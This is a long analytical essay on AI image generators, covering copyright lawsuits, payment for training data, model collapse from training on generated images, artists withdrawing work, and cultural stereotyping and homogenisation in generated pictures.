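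Illustrators and photographers have better evidence than those authors did. On the stock-image site, sales of human-made pictures fell by 28 per cent after generated images arrived. But that figure covers whole markets, so a particular photographer would still have to show a loss of their own. A court also has to judge the defendant's copying, and the loss might have occurred without unlicensed copying. Adobe says it trained its first Firefly model on licensed stock pictures and works out of copyright. If such a generator reduces sales just as much, the damage comes from cheap images and not from unlicensed training.

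The dilution argument is strongest against the largest suppliers. A photographer can more easily blame a company that makes most of the generated images than one of fifty small companies, each responsible for a fiftieth of the harm.

### The image lawsuits

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September, objecting that its generator could draw characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. Midjourney argues that training on such pictures is fair use. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI but rejected broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The order covered only AI work that led to pictures and videos for consumers, and Midjourney asked the court to lift that limit. *Midjourney* (Сизов, 2026) reports its argument that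 if the studios train models for internal storyboards on unlicensed work, the practice is customary in the industry. The studios' lead lawyer had called the requests a fishing expedition and said the studios did not want to close Midjourney down.

Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case by relying on a Supreme Court decision of March 2026 that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against companies that deliberately promote infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). On 29 September the magistrate judge approved a procedure under which Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). The lawyers will learn far more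 than the public ever has about what a leading generator was trained on, though the public may not see any of the data.

The studios may not need the dilution argument, because a picture of Darth Vader is close to an ordinary copy. The suit by Karla Ortiz, Sarah Andersen and other artists is a harder test because it is partly about imitation of their styles, which copyright does not protect. In August 2024 a federal judge let their main copyright claims proceed against Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and DeviantArt. In July 2026 a car-photography company, Evox, sued the same companies except Midjourney over at least 100,000 photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

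Getty Images sued Stability AI in both Britain and the United States. During the London trial it dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. A developer that can choose where to train can therefore avoid some countries' rules, which is easier for large companies than for small ones. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the remaining copyright claim, ruling that Stable Diffusion does not store copies of Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow point about its trademarks appearing in generated images, and received permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

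### For and against paying for training

Payment could sustain human work when attention no longer does. In Chaimanowong's model, people choose between making a picture themselves at some cost, generating one for nothing, and leaving the platform. A picture of a given kind earns an amount proportional to

(p/q)^α,

where p is the share of viewers who want that kind, q is the supply of it, and α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and generated images push supply to four times demand, each picture earns half as much as it would in a balanced market. The generator floods some subjects and neglects others. Chaimanowong shows that a platform can raise its own profit by paying some creators extra, which leads more people to make the neglected pictures by hand. The platform doesn't need to know which pictures are generated. The model assumes that AI users take whatever the generator gives them, so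 it fits casual users better than careful ones. Chaimanowong also cites research in which platforms earned most when they paid creators nothing, so it would be unwise to count on companies volunteering.

One argument against compulsory payment is that it could increase concentration. OpenAI and Google can afford to license billions of pictures, but a university group or a new company may not be able to. Strict copyright could leave the public with fewer generators and artists with fewer buyers. The economists' February 2025 report discusses compulsory licensing as a middle way, in which any developer could train on protected works for a fixed fee, much as musicians can record a cover version without negotiating. Critics object that the fee would be the same for an unusual painting and a routine product photograph.

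Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, doubts that human work would disappear from the market. If AI supplied everything, Li argues, nobody would earn anything by creating, so AI would have only old material to learn from. Its output would go stale, and people could again earn money from new work. The argument implies that some human creators would remain, but it does not establish how many or whether they would earn a living.

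Yang and Zhang model a regulator that decides how much AI developers must pay for the work they train on and how much copyright protection generated work receives. The most skilled people create by hand, those of middling skill use AI, and the least skilled create nothing. An AI company buys or takes human work in the first period and uses it to improve its model for the second. When developers already have plenty of pictures, free training is best for everyone, because it makes the tools better and cheaper and the models do not depend on new human work. When pictures are scarce, better models require new ones. Free training then discourages the people who would make them, which can leave both the models and society worse off.

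Strong copyright for generated pictures makes that second problem worse, because it draws more people away from making pictures by hand. Yang and Zhang find that when data is scarce, letting AI companies train without paying creators helps if this copyright is weak and does harm if it is strong. They also find that a regulator who cares most about AI progress should require more payment to creators than one who cares most about consumers.

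Yang and Zhang treat data as plentiful for video and scarce for language. Images probably fall in between. The web holds a vast stock of old photographs, but pictures of new products, fashions and places come only from people who are still working.

Their model leaves out market power by assuming that competition forces the AI company to give users the best value it can without making a loss. A dominant company could keep the savings from free training as profit, but it could also have more reason to pay artists voluntarily. Suppose $10 million a year would keep illustrators producing new pictures worth $30 million to developers in total. A single developer would gain the whole $30 million and might pay. If ten equal developers could all train on the same public pictures, each would gain $3 million, and none would pay the $10 million alone. Raghavan makes a related point, that variety benefits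 developers who train on public images but earns its creators nothing. A legal duty to pay would solve the problem in the ten-developer case, provided the cost did not drive most of them out of the market.

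## Whether the narrowing feeds on itself

The fifth premise is that later models and later tastes build on what generators produce now. Yang and Zhang's warning that free training could discourage the people who make new pictures is one version of it. New models could learn from generated images, artists could stop publishing work for models to learn from, or people could come to expect and imitate what generators make. Each of these could happen without the others.

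### How model collapse works

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models that train, generation after generation, on the output of earlier models. Suppose a very simple model describes lake pictures by one number, their brightness, and assumes that brightness follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a variance of 1. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and here it stands for variety. The model draws 100 values. A new model then fits a bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean m and variance v that make those 100 values most probable:

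m = (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀) / 100 and v = Σ (xᵢ − m)² / 100.

The fitted mean always sits in the middle of its own sample, so the values lie slightly closer to it than to the true mean. As Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, show for any sample size n, this multiplies the expected variance by (n − 1)/n. With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent. If each new model learns only from its predecessor's samples, the loss repeats, and after 100 rounds the expected variance is

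0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Most chains of models keep less of their variance than this average. In a few chains the variance drifts upwards by chance, which raises the average, but the median chain keeps only about 13 per cent.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the expected variance in every round, but Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* that the variance still shrinks to zero, so variety disappears. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeating this shrinks it over time, just as a 10 per cent loss followed by a 10 per cent gain leaves 99 per cent of the original amount.

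A kind of picture can also disappear entirely. If 3 per cent of a model's pictures of lakes are foggy, a sample of 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing none. A model trained only on a sample with no foggy lakes cannot learn from it to make them.

Chance removes very little variance when samples are large. With a million pictures per round, 100 rounds would remove 0.01 per cent of it. Commercial generators train on hundreds of millions of pictures or more, so guidance is probably a bigger danger than chance, because it is designed to make a model favour its most typical pictures. Alemohammad and colleagues represent this by multiplying the variance of the samples by a factor λ below 1. If λ is 0.8, each round removes a fifth of the variance however large the sample, and 11 per cent is left after ten rounds.

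### The early image experiments and the reply

In work first released in 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues also ran the loop with image models. They trained one model on 70,000 photographs of faces and another on handwritten digits, then trained each successor only on its predecessor's output. Without guidance or a similar setting, both quality and diversity fell within five generations, and by the tenth the digits were illegible. With such a setting, the digits stayed realistic, but their variety shrank to almost one version of each digit.

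Adding the original photographs to the training data in every round slowed the decline but did not stop it. When each generation of models received enough new real pictures, quality and diversity held up. A modest number of generated pictures could help, because they carried information from real pictures used to train earlier models.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most experiments on model collapse discarded the old data in each round, whereas on the web new material joins the old. They trained small image models on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face photographs. When they replaced the real faces with generated ones, the models ended up producing variations on a single face. When they added the generated faces to the existing data instead, errors rose far more slowly.

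Some variety disappeared even then. The faces still differed in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories. This loss barely affects whether the models work, but it matters more for variety because the less common features disappeared first.

The bell curve explains why adding data helps. If every round adds 100 values, the batch in round t makes up 1/t of the collection and shifts the fitted mean only 1/t as far. The expected loss of variance over all rounds is then at most

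(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) / 100 ≈ 1.64 / 100,

so more than 98 per cent of the variance survives, against 37 per cent after 100 rounds of replacement.

Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they use different definitions and assumptions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause it, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that it persists when real and generated data are mixed. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that the same results can count as collapse under one definition but not another. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for errors that keep getting worse, while others also apply it to a lasting error that stops growing. Barzilai and Shamir proved in *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) that adding data prevents collapse under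 standard conditions, but they also constructed artificial cases in which collapse happens very quickly even when data is added.

### New real pictures among generated ones

Turgeman and Tirer study a more realistic case, in which new real data arrives mixed with generated data and nobody can tell them apart. They prove that any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually brings a bell-curve model back to the true distribution. As long as generated data makes up less than half of each new batch, the error shrinks at the same rate as with real data alone, though from a higher level. Above half, it shrinks more slowly. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data if 90 per cent of new data is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 99 per cent is.

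They also trained a small diffusion model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. Whenever the new data included some real pictures, the model scored better in every round than it had at the start. Without real pictures, it never improved, but it did not get steadily worse either. The score combines quality and variety, so the experiment does not show what happened to variety alone.

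The proof assumes that a model's output faithfully reflects what the model has learned, which guidance prevents. A simple calculation, offered as an illustration and not a published result, combines the two. Let a be the generated share of new pictures, and let guidance multiply their variance by λ. In a growing collection whose real pictures have a variance of 1, the variance V settles where

V = aλV + (1 − a), which gives V = (1 − a) / (1 − aλ).

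With λ at 0.8, the variance settles at 0.83 if half of the new pictures are generated and at 0.36 if nine tenths are. With no new real pictures it falls towards zero, but slowly, and 43 per cent remains after 100 equal batches. When guidance is part of the loop, adding data greatly slows the narrowing but does not prevent it, and the share of new human work determines the level at which variety settles.

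### What developers let into the training data

Generated images have been reaching training collections for years. Alemohammad and colleagues found images from several early generators in LAION-5B, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Developers now try to remove generated images, mainly because training on them makes their models' output look worse.

The Chinese company Meituan gives the fullest account of how generated images in the training data affect a model. According to its *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), even a small fraction of them gave the model's output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. Training seemed to go faster at first, but the model settled early into a narrow range and could not become much more realistic later. Meituan therefore removes generated images from the main training stages and allows only hand-picked ones in a later stage. It also uses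 a detector of AI images as one of its reward models, so the generator gets a higher reward for pictures that look real.

Such precautions are common among developers who publish their methods. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, reports that Z-Image and Wan-Image use a dedicated detector for generated images early in their filtering. HunyuanImage 3.0's filtering also excludes an entire data source if too many of its pictures are generated, since a detector misses some of them. According to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report*, removing duplicates and generated images cut a collection from about 5 billion pictures to 3 billion. The report does not give separate figures for the two, so generated images could make up anywhere from a small share to most of the 2 billion removed.

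Detectors work much better on some generators than on others. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) reports that a detector called SAFE correctly classified every image in a set from the older generator ProGAN, but only 60 per cent of a set of generated faces and 47 per cent of pictures from a face-swapping program. The developers' own detectors may be better, but edited photographs are harder for them to classify, because a filter has to label a real shoe on a generated background as either real or generated.

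Training data can lose variety even when generated images are kept out. The LongCat team also discards every picture that scores below 4.5 on the LAION aesthetic predictor. It limits illustrations, cartoons and anime to about 0.5 per cent of the first training stage and 2.5 per cent of the next, because too many of them early on made the model worse at realistic pictures. These choices can narrow the output of a single generation of models, without any feedback loop.

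Having few suppliers can either worsen this loop or limit it. If most of the images that get past the filters come from one or two models, they share the same gaps, whereas with many independent models, one might still draw the foggy lakes that another has lost. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In that analysis, a model can train entirely on another's output without collapsing, provided the other keeps learning from stable data. It collapses if any chain of models leads back to one that no longer learns from such data. If dozens of small developers trained their models on one company's images, they would all depend on how well that company maintained its own data.

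On the other hand, a few familiar generators are easier to detect than hundreds of obscure ones. A large company can also put a hidden watermark in its pictures so that every developer can filter them out. Alemohammad and colleagues warn that if watermarked pictures get past the filters, later models could learn the mark and amplify it.

### Photographers who upload less

The share of new human work also depends on whether people keep publishing it. Pixiv's illustrators posted less after a generator flooded their market, and artists may also hold work back because they object to AI training. The best evidence on this comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. In August 2020 it released a set of 25,000 nature photographs that companies could use to train AI. The photographers were not paid and could opt out only by deleting their pictures.

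*AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared 8,298 photographers who had pictures in Unsplash's dataset with 3,754 whose pictures were eligible but left out. Unsplash had queried its database for up to 25,000 eligible pictures without specifying an order, so the selection was close to random. That makes the comparison stronger than most studies of artists' reactions to AI.

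The selected photographers uploaded about one picture fewer a month than they otherwise would have, a fall of 37 per cent from their earlier average of 2.9. The fall was 22 per cent for those with one picture in the set and 45 per cent for those with several. It was also larger among photographers who advertised that they were available for hire, and it grew from about 35 to 49 per cent after Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. Uploads of the kind Unsplash's editors pick out as special fell most, by about 60 per cent.

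Few people left the site altogether. By May 2023, about 4.5 per cent of the selected photographers' accounts had disappeared, compared with 3.8 per cent of the others. The selected photographers also did not withdraw their old work on a large scale, and their pictures were slightly more likely than other pictures to still be on the site.

They also seem to have kept taking photographs. Among 1,084 people whose Instagram accounts the researchers could trace, the selected photographers cut their uploads to Unsplash but not to Instagram. The drop in Unsplash uploads therefore reduces the supply of training data only to the extent that developers cannot use pictures posted elsewhere.

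New uploads by the selected group became about 5 per cent more similar to the site's older pictures, mostly because the mix of people who kept uploading changed. Individual photographers hardly altered their subjects. The similarity measure is based on the keywords that photographers attached to their pictures, so it does not cover light, composition or style.

Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole catalogue for commercial AI would have cut new uploads by 39 per cent over about three years, although they say by half in their introduction. Both estimates hold only if everyone would have reacted like the selected nature photographers. People may resent a site's decision more when it singles them out than when it treats everyone alike. Unsplash's contributors also mostly give their pictures away, so they lose little by stopping, while photographers who live on stock-image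 sales would lose more.

Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied DeviantArt, an art-sharing site that launched its own image generator on 11 November 2022 and at first made members' work available for AI training by default. Among artists who did not use AI, digital artists then published 21 per cent fewer works relative to makers of physical crafts. The works they did publish were as good as before, based on data from artists who also posted on Instagram.

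The generator and the training policy were introduced on the same day, so Lin's comparison cannot separate artists who feared competition from those who objected to the use of their work. The Unsplash study is better on that point, because photographers in 2020 were reacting only to AI training, before good public generators existed. Neither study tested how the missing pictures affected a later model, so nobody has observed the whole loop from discouraged artists to narrower output.

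The bell-curve formula gives a rough idea of how much such a loss could matter. If half of all new pictures are generated and human uploads then fall by 37 per cent, the human share drops from 50 to 39 per cent and the variance settles at 0.76 instead of 0.83. The change is noticeable but far from a collapse, and it would be smaller for a developer that filtered out most of the generated images.

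Payment and control over the terms seem to weaken this loop. The selected photographers were three times as likely as the others to join Unsplash+, which pays contributors and forbids AI training on their pictures. Banning AI tools may have mixed results. Peukert and colleagues cite a study of an Asian art platform where a ban made the artists who stayed more active, while those with copyright concerns still posted less.

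Concentration among the sites that supply training pictures could make artists' withdrawal more damaging. Unsplash's photographers could object to one site and keep posting to another. If the main sites all licensed their pictures to the same two or three AI companies, switching sites would achieve little, and artists could refuse only by publishing nothing.

### Taste and habit

A developer with a perfect filter and plenty of new human work would still tune its model to what people like, and people may come to like what they see most often. In the earlier example of preference tuning, a modest preference for sunsets raised their share of lake pictures from 60 to 80 per cent. If the developer tunes each new model from the last and the preference stays the same, the share rises to 92 per cent in the next round and 97 in the one after. If viewers also grow fonder of sunsets as they see more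 of them, the share rises faster.

Developers can avoid stacking one round of tuning on another. The LongCat team built its image-editing model from a version of the generator saved before the final tuning, because the tuned versions had a narrower range and learned new tasks less well. The team has also published that earlier version, so outside developers can do the same.

The evidence that habits last comes from text. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which people's work remained more alike after they lost access to AI help. If that holds for pictures, a designer who had used one generator for a year would still draw lakes like the generator's when working by hand. To test this, researchers would have to take the generator away and compare what its users drew next with the work of people who had never used one.

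*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) also describes a possible feedback loop for language models, in which models narrow what users write and then learn from that writing. Its experiment tested only the models, and the claim that users' writing becomes more alike comes from studies it cites. Peter and colleagues asked eight families of models for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and 50 answers to each, and compared versions from before and after the final tuning. Tuning changed which solutions the models mentioned and narrowed the range, though a model trained specially on climate questions kept more of it.

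The picture studies cover people who still had access to the tool. The familiar styles of Zhou and Lee's adopters and the stock phrases on CivitAI could reflect a change in taste, but the model's defaults would produce much the same pattern. An artist who stopped using the tool might return immediately to their old style.

There are also signs of the opposite reaction. Human artists on the stock-image site moved away from the subjects that generated images had crowded, and people in the car-design studies came to like unusual designs more after seeing them repeatedly. Viewers may therefore tire of a look that appears everywhere, as they usually do with fashions, which would push the next round of tuning towards something new.

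Concentration probably matters most in this feedback loop, because a company with hundreds of millions of users both shows them its pictures and collects the ratings that shape its next model. With many suppliers, groups of users could develop different tastes, and each group's ratings would shape a different model. A single company could get a similar effect by tuning separate versions for different tastes, or by collecting ratings from people who have already seen hundreds of its pictures and may be more willing than first-time viewers to choose a less typical one.

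## Whose visual culture the models reproduce

Tastes in pictures differ between countries as well as between people, and users in very different countries now rely on the same few models. Cultural homogenisation means that different societies' pictures become more alike. This can happen even as people see more variety within their own society.

### Trade between two countries

In *The Fate of Culture*, an essay on the theme of his book *Creative Destruction* (2002), the economist Tyler Cowen uses this distinction to defend cultural trade. When one society sells an artwork to another, the buyers have more to choose from, but the two societies become more alike. Cowen calls such societies "commonly diverse" in a passage of the book quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2012).

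Suppose two countries of equal size each have one traditional style of picture. The table gives the chance that two pictures chosen at random differ in style. The numbers are invented. The generator in the last two rows can draw only in a single style of its own.

| Where each country's pictures come from | Two pictures from the same country | One picture from each country | Two pictures from anywhere |
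|---|---|---|---|
| Its own tradition only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half its own tradition, half the other's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half its own tradition, half the generator | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| One tenth its own tradition, nine tenths the generator | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.185 |

Trade has the effect Cowen describes, and the overall variety of the pictures stays the same. Even a generator with one style adds variety when it supplies half of the pictures. When it supplies nine tenths, the two countries look nearly the same and neither has much variety. Cowen's argument therefore applies to image generators only if their output is varied or leaves room for local work. The Ghibli craze was closer to the second row, since it gave people in Germany a Japanese studio's style as a new option for pictures of their cats.

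Cowen admits that trade has costs. Tahitians neglected or abandoned making fine bark cloth because it did not pay or had lost status to Western goods. Cowen thinks some small cultures survive only because they have little internal variety, so wider choice undermines them. But many arts that look ancient grew out of trade. The Inuit of Canada did little sculpture until an outsider introduced them to soapstone carving in 1948, and the beads in South African Ndebele beadwork first came from what is now the Czech Republic. A reviewer of the book was only "half-convinced", partly because Cowen never defines cultural diversity (*Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!*, 2003).

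UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) makes the opposing case that cultural goods carry identities, values and meanings, so governments must not treat them as having only commercial value. Globalisation makes cultural exchange easier but risks an imbalance between rich and poor countries. The convention therefore affirms each state's sovereign right to protect cultural expression on its territory, though it also asks states to stay open to other cultures. It seems to cover generated pictures, because its definition of cultural diversity includes artistic work "whatever the means and technologies used".

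Cowen measures variety by the choices open to an individual, wherever they come from, while the convention is about the ability of groups, including minorities and indigenous peoples, to make and pass on their own work. If Tahitians can buy prints from fifty countries but nobody makes bark cloth any more, variety has risen by Cowen's measure and fallen by the convention's.

### Whether a model knows what banku is

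An image generator could bring every country's styles to everyone, but only if it has learned them. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CuRe* with 300 items from 64 countries, 50 each for food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. One item was banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. When the prompt gave only the name, the generator drew a bank. When the prompt added Ghana, it drew a man. It drew a dumpling only when the prompt also specified one, and the dumpling looked generic to a Ghanaian.

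Three people from each country then rated pictures by three generators from 1 to 5 for how likely they would be to find such an image in their country. Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 2.72, FLUX.1 2.81 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 2.99. On a public leaderboard where people choose the better of two pictures, the newest of these models would beat the oldest about 93 per cent of the time. Its pictures were therefore much better liked, but only about a quarter of a point more culturally accurate. None of the three is a leading generator today, and newer ones may well depict banku correctly.

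The same test suggests that measures of variety can mislead. Pictures of an item that changed a lot as the prompt became more detailed tended to get lower ratings (the correlations ran from −0.20 to −0.30 for the two better models). A set showing a bank, a man and a dumpling is varied only because the model was guessing. Automatic checks of accuracy are not much help either. None of the scores that Rege and colleagues tried correlated much above 0.5 with people's judgements, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they used as a judge, confused the Korean festival Chuseok with Chinese culture.

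### How people see their own countries

In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) set out to build a checklist for cultural accuracy. Specialists in culture argued in workshops that no universal test could work, so the researchers instead asked people to judge pictures of their own countries. The project had 59 participants from 19 countries. For the final evaluation, the researchers made 312 pictures with Gemini, three for each of 13 prompts in eight countries, on themes such as breakfast, birthdays and families. Each country's group, made up of a member of the research team and two or three others, rated the pictures.

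Groups from several countries saw stereotypes in nearly three quarters of the AI-generated pictures and found about half of those demeaning. The Ugandan group called 60 per cent of its pictures demeaning, largely because they showed only poor, rural scenes, even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala. The Nigerian group objected to 3 per cent. The Swiss group found all its pictures stereotyped but none demeaning, since Switzerland promotes the same idealised image to tourists.

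The pictures also mixed up the cultures of neighbouring countries. Kazakh evaluators saw Kyrgyz, Chinese, Mongolian and Russian elements in pictures of their own country, and South Koreans saw Chinese and Japanese ones. One Swiss picture showed Bavarian lederhosen, which only the German-speaking member of the Swiss group noticed.

When a prompt names a country, the model can do the reverse of what trade does in Cowen's account. It reduces Uganda to villages, Ireland to pints of Guinness and Mexico to Day of the Dead decorations, so its images show less variety within each country than really exists and make distant countries look more different from one another than they are. Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, become hard to tell apart. A study that measured only the difference between countries might find no homogenisation, because the stereotypes would increase that difference.

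The percentages are rough. The research team recruited only 16 evaluators from outside the team, and it chose them by convenience. Agreement among evaluators in the same group ranged from −0.06 in Nigeria to 0.53 in Pakistan, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Nigerian group, two men who no longer lived in the country rated one picture highly, while the only woman, who still lived there, found it demeaning.

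Brigitta Iványi-Bitter, Tibor Bacsi and Szilárd Szakács found similar blurring in AI images of Hungarian heritage. Their study, published in the *Homogenised Heritage* issue of the Budapest design journal Disegno, had four open models generate pictures of buildings, paintings and folk art. Raters gave 87 pictures of Hungarian subjects an average of 4.22 for technical quality but 1.92 for cultural fit. A request for a Hungarian street could produce a postcard view of no particular European town.

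The second figure, 1.92, can't be right, because the article's average cultural-fit scores for the four models on the Hungarian pictures run from 2.49 to 2.78. The article also describes the rating scale as 1 to 7 in one place and 1 to 5 in another. If the true average is about 2.6, the gap shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.6, which is still wide. Each country had only about three raters, and their agreement was 0.20 to 0.29 on the same kind of scale, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually want.

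Switching generators seems to help little. The models' averages were close in both Rege and colleagues' test and the Hungarian one, though most of the models came from one company, Stability AI. A man from Myanmar told Kiden and colleagues that he had tried almost every AI platform without getting a recognisable picture of Rohingya people, a Muslim minority there. More suppliers would not help him if they all trained on a web that contains few pictures of his community.

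### When the prompt names no country

Many requests mention no culture, so whose life the picture shows depends on the model's defaults. In a workshop, a request for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced American bacon and eggs. The most systematic evidence comes from *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 28,000 generated pictures of people. It used 70 values from a widely used psychological theory, such as success, care and freedom. Each value had two prompts, one for its presence ("a successful person") and one for its absence ("an unsuccessful person"), and four models each generated 50 pictures per prompt.

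A vision model described every picture, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 56 kinds of situation, such as office work. They used the inverse of the Herfindahl index to calculate the effective number of situations for each value. Fifty pictures of one value contained the equivalent of only 3.5 equally common situations. Success had the narrowest range, with 62.8 per cent of its pictures showing a man in a suit at an office desk.

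In an earlier cross-cultural survey, people listed typical situations for the same values. Their answers covered an effective 15.2 situations, against about 3.5 for the models. For success, they mentioned athletic training and exams as well as careers. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because listing situations in words is a different task from drawing one person, and many people asked to draw "a successful person" might also draw someone in a suit. But the survey shows that many other pictures would have made sense, and the models rarely produced them.

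The pictures also divided the values by gender. Men made up 86.7 per cent of the people shown as creative, 82.3 per cent of the ambitious and 81.2 per cent of the successful. Pictures of freedom, pleasure and enjoying life more often featured women, and the most common picture of pleasure was a woman in swimwear on a beach. Men also appeared in 84.8 per cent of the pictures of people who lacked a value, so they were not shown only in a good light. Old people were rare except in pictures of wisdom, humility and respect for tradition, and children almost never appeared on their own.

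De Rosa Palmini and colleagues also broadened the output by giving the model extra descriptions of neglected kinds of scene, without changing the user's prompt. The narrowness is therefore partly the result of choices that developers could change.

### Mean images

Media theorists had described much of this before anyone measured it. In the 2023 essay *Mean Images*, the artist Hito Steyerl calls generated pictures statistical renderings that converge on the average, a "hallucinated mediocrity". The title plays on "mean" as average, shabby and nasty. Steyerl asked Stable Diffusion for "an image of hito steyerl", got an unflattering portrait, and interpreted it as society's view of the artist, filtered through average internet rubbish.

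Image generators draw sharp faces, whereas the average of a thousand faces is a blur, like the composite portraits that the Victorian eugenicist Francis Galton made by layering photographs. The claim about averages is therefore wrong if taken literally. Guidance steers generators towards the most typical picture, and preference tuning steers them towards the best-liked one, which may be far from average. Steyerl partly recognises this when she notes that the pictures also converge on "extreme and unattainable outliers", such as starved bodies. Preference tuning also pushed generated faces towards extremes.

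Much of the essay concerns other harms, which do not depend on how varied generated pictures are. Microsoft put Steyerl's name and photographs in a dataset for training face recognition, and moderators in Germany told interviewers about depression after months of viewing violent and sexual material.

### Platform realism

In *Platform Realism*, the visual culture scholar Roland Meyer argues that commercial generators share an aesthetic aimed at producing pictures that match a verbal label, meet viewers' expectations and look like older media. On this account, a generated picture of a sunny park is closer to a stock photograph, which stages a general idea such as teamwork, than to a photograph of an actual park.

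The man at the desk fits the first of these well, since he represents success more than any particular person. Values such as benevolence fit less well, because the models used nearly five situations to depict them. UZH News' *False Heroes* reports Meyer's related view that commercial tools readily produce "hypermasculine men and superfeminine women". The study of values supports Meyer's point about gender stereotypes, though it measured who appeared in which role, not how muscular or feminine they looked.

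Meyer's first example of the role of expectations is the beauty filter, which relied on a small group of raters who were mostly male and Western. His second example is weaker. He asked Midjourney for a "family" in March 2023, when version 5 drew a more varied range of people, and again in June, when nearly everyone was white again. Meyer infers that customers had disliked the change, but the pictures show only that the default changed, not why.

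Companies can also change a default without retraining the model. Meyer describes how ChatGPT rewrote a request for a family before passing it to the image model, adding details such as a picnic and a mix of ethnicities. When Google's Gemini did something similar with historical subjects in 2024, it drew female popes and black Nazis, and Google suspended the feature. With only a few suppliers, one such hidden instruction can determine what families look like in the images many people generate.

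Meyer also argues that generators are inherently nostalgic because they learn only from pictures made before a cut-off date. The community evaluations give this some support. Five of the eight groups said the clothes were too elaborate or out of date, Pakistani evaluators saw no contemporary buildings, and a Ugandan asked why a house needed a grass-thatched roof in 2025. But the cut-off date does not explain this well, because Kampala had tower blocks long before it. The more likely cause is which pictures people took and posted. Rege and colleagues cite a finding that tourists took about 47 per cent of the photographs from underrepresented countries in one large collection, and tourists tend to photograph huts and festivals.

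### More people making pictures

All this evidence concerns images made from short text prompts, which are only part of how people use the models. Someone who can't draw, and who writes in Hindi or Tamil, can now make a wedding invitation or a poster for a local shop without hiring anyone. India was the largest market for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in May 2026. Many users also start from a photograph, and the tests of cultural accuracy leave out pictures made this way. A restored picture of someone's grandmother keeps her face and probably her sari, even if the lighting is generic.

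People in India made a billion images in the first weeks, which shows how far the tool spread but doesn't measure how varied the images were. An app could offer the prompt formats popular there in any country. A billion pictures of Indian families in one lighting style could greatly increase the variety of faces in the world's generated images while reducing the variety of styles in India.

The limited evidence so far suggests that models from other parts of the world do little to remedy this narrowness. In the study of values, Alibaba's Qwen-Image was about as narrow as Gemini and FLUX.2, and the differences among the three were not statistically significant. All of the prompts were in English, which may have favoured English-language associations. But in the test on abstract Chinese words, American models expressed the words better than Chinese ones. A developer's nationality matters less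 than the pictures and captions used in training, and developers everywhere draw heavily on the same web.

The Hungarian study proposes a more targeted approach for Hungary, Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Museums and archives would supply pictures with captions in the local languages, developers would adapt an existing model to them, using small add-ons to keep the cost down, and experts would check the results. But participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops worried that communities could lose control of the material they handed over. Some suggested blocking a model from depicting small communities that do not want to take part.

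### Film, television and older fears

Many people feared that photography would kill painting, and governments have spent decades trying to limit American film and television. Cowen notes that Canada made radio stations play domestic music, while Spain, South Korea and Brazil required cinemas to show domestic films. Yet local culture often did well in the market. When Cowen wrote, domestic music had 96 per cent of sales in India, 81 per cent in Egypt and 73 per cent in Brazil, and the Netherlands produced most of its own bestsellers. Cowen concedes that the critics' best case is film, where Hollywood was very successful abroad.

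The art historian Julian Stallabrass argues in *Memories of the Present* that earlier fears were at least partly justified and that generators continue an old standardisation. He points out, from the same history, that producers have long copied successful works with small variations and that television tends to turn everything into soap opera. Some of this standardised imagery has passed into the models. Mexican evaluators blamed the Pixar film *Coco* for the bright decorations in their pictures, and South Korean evaluators thought many of theirs looked more like television dramas than real life.

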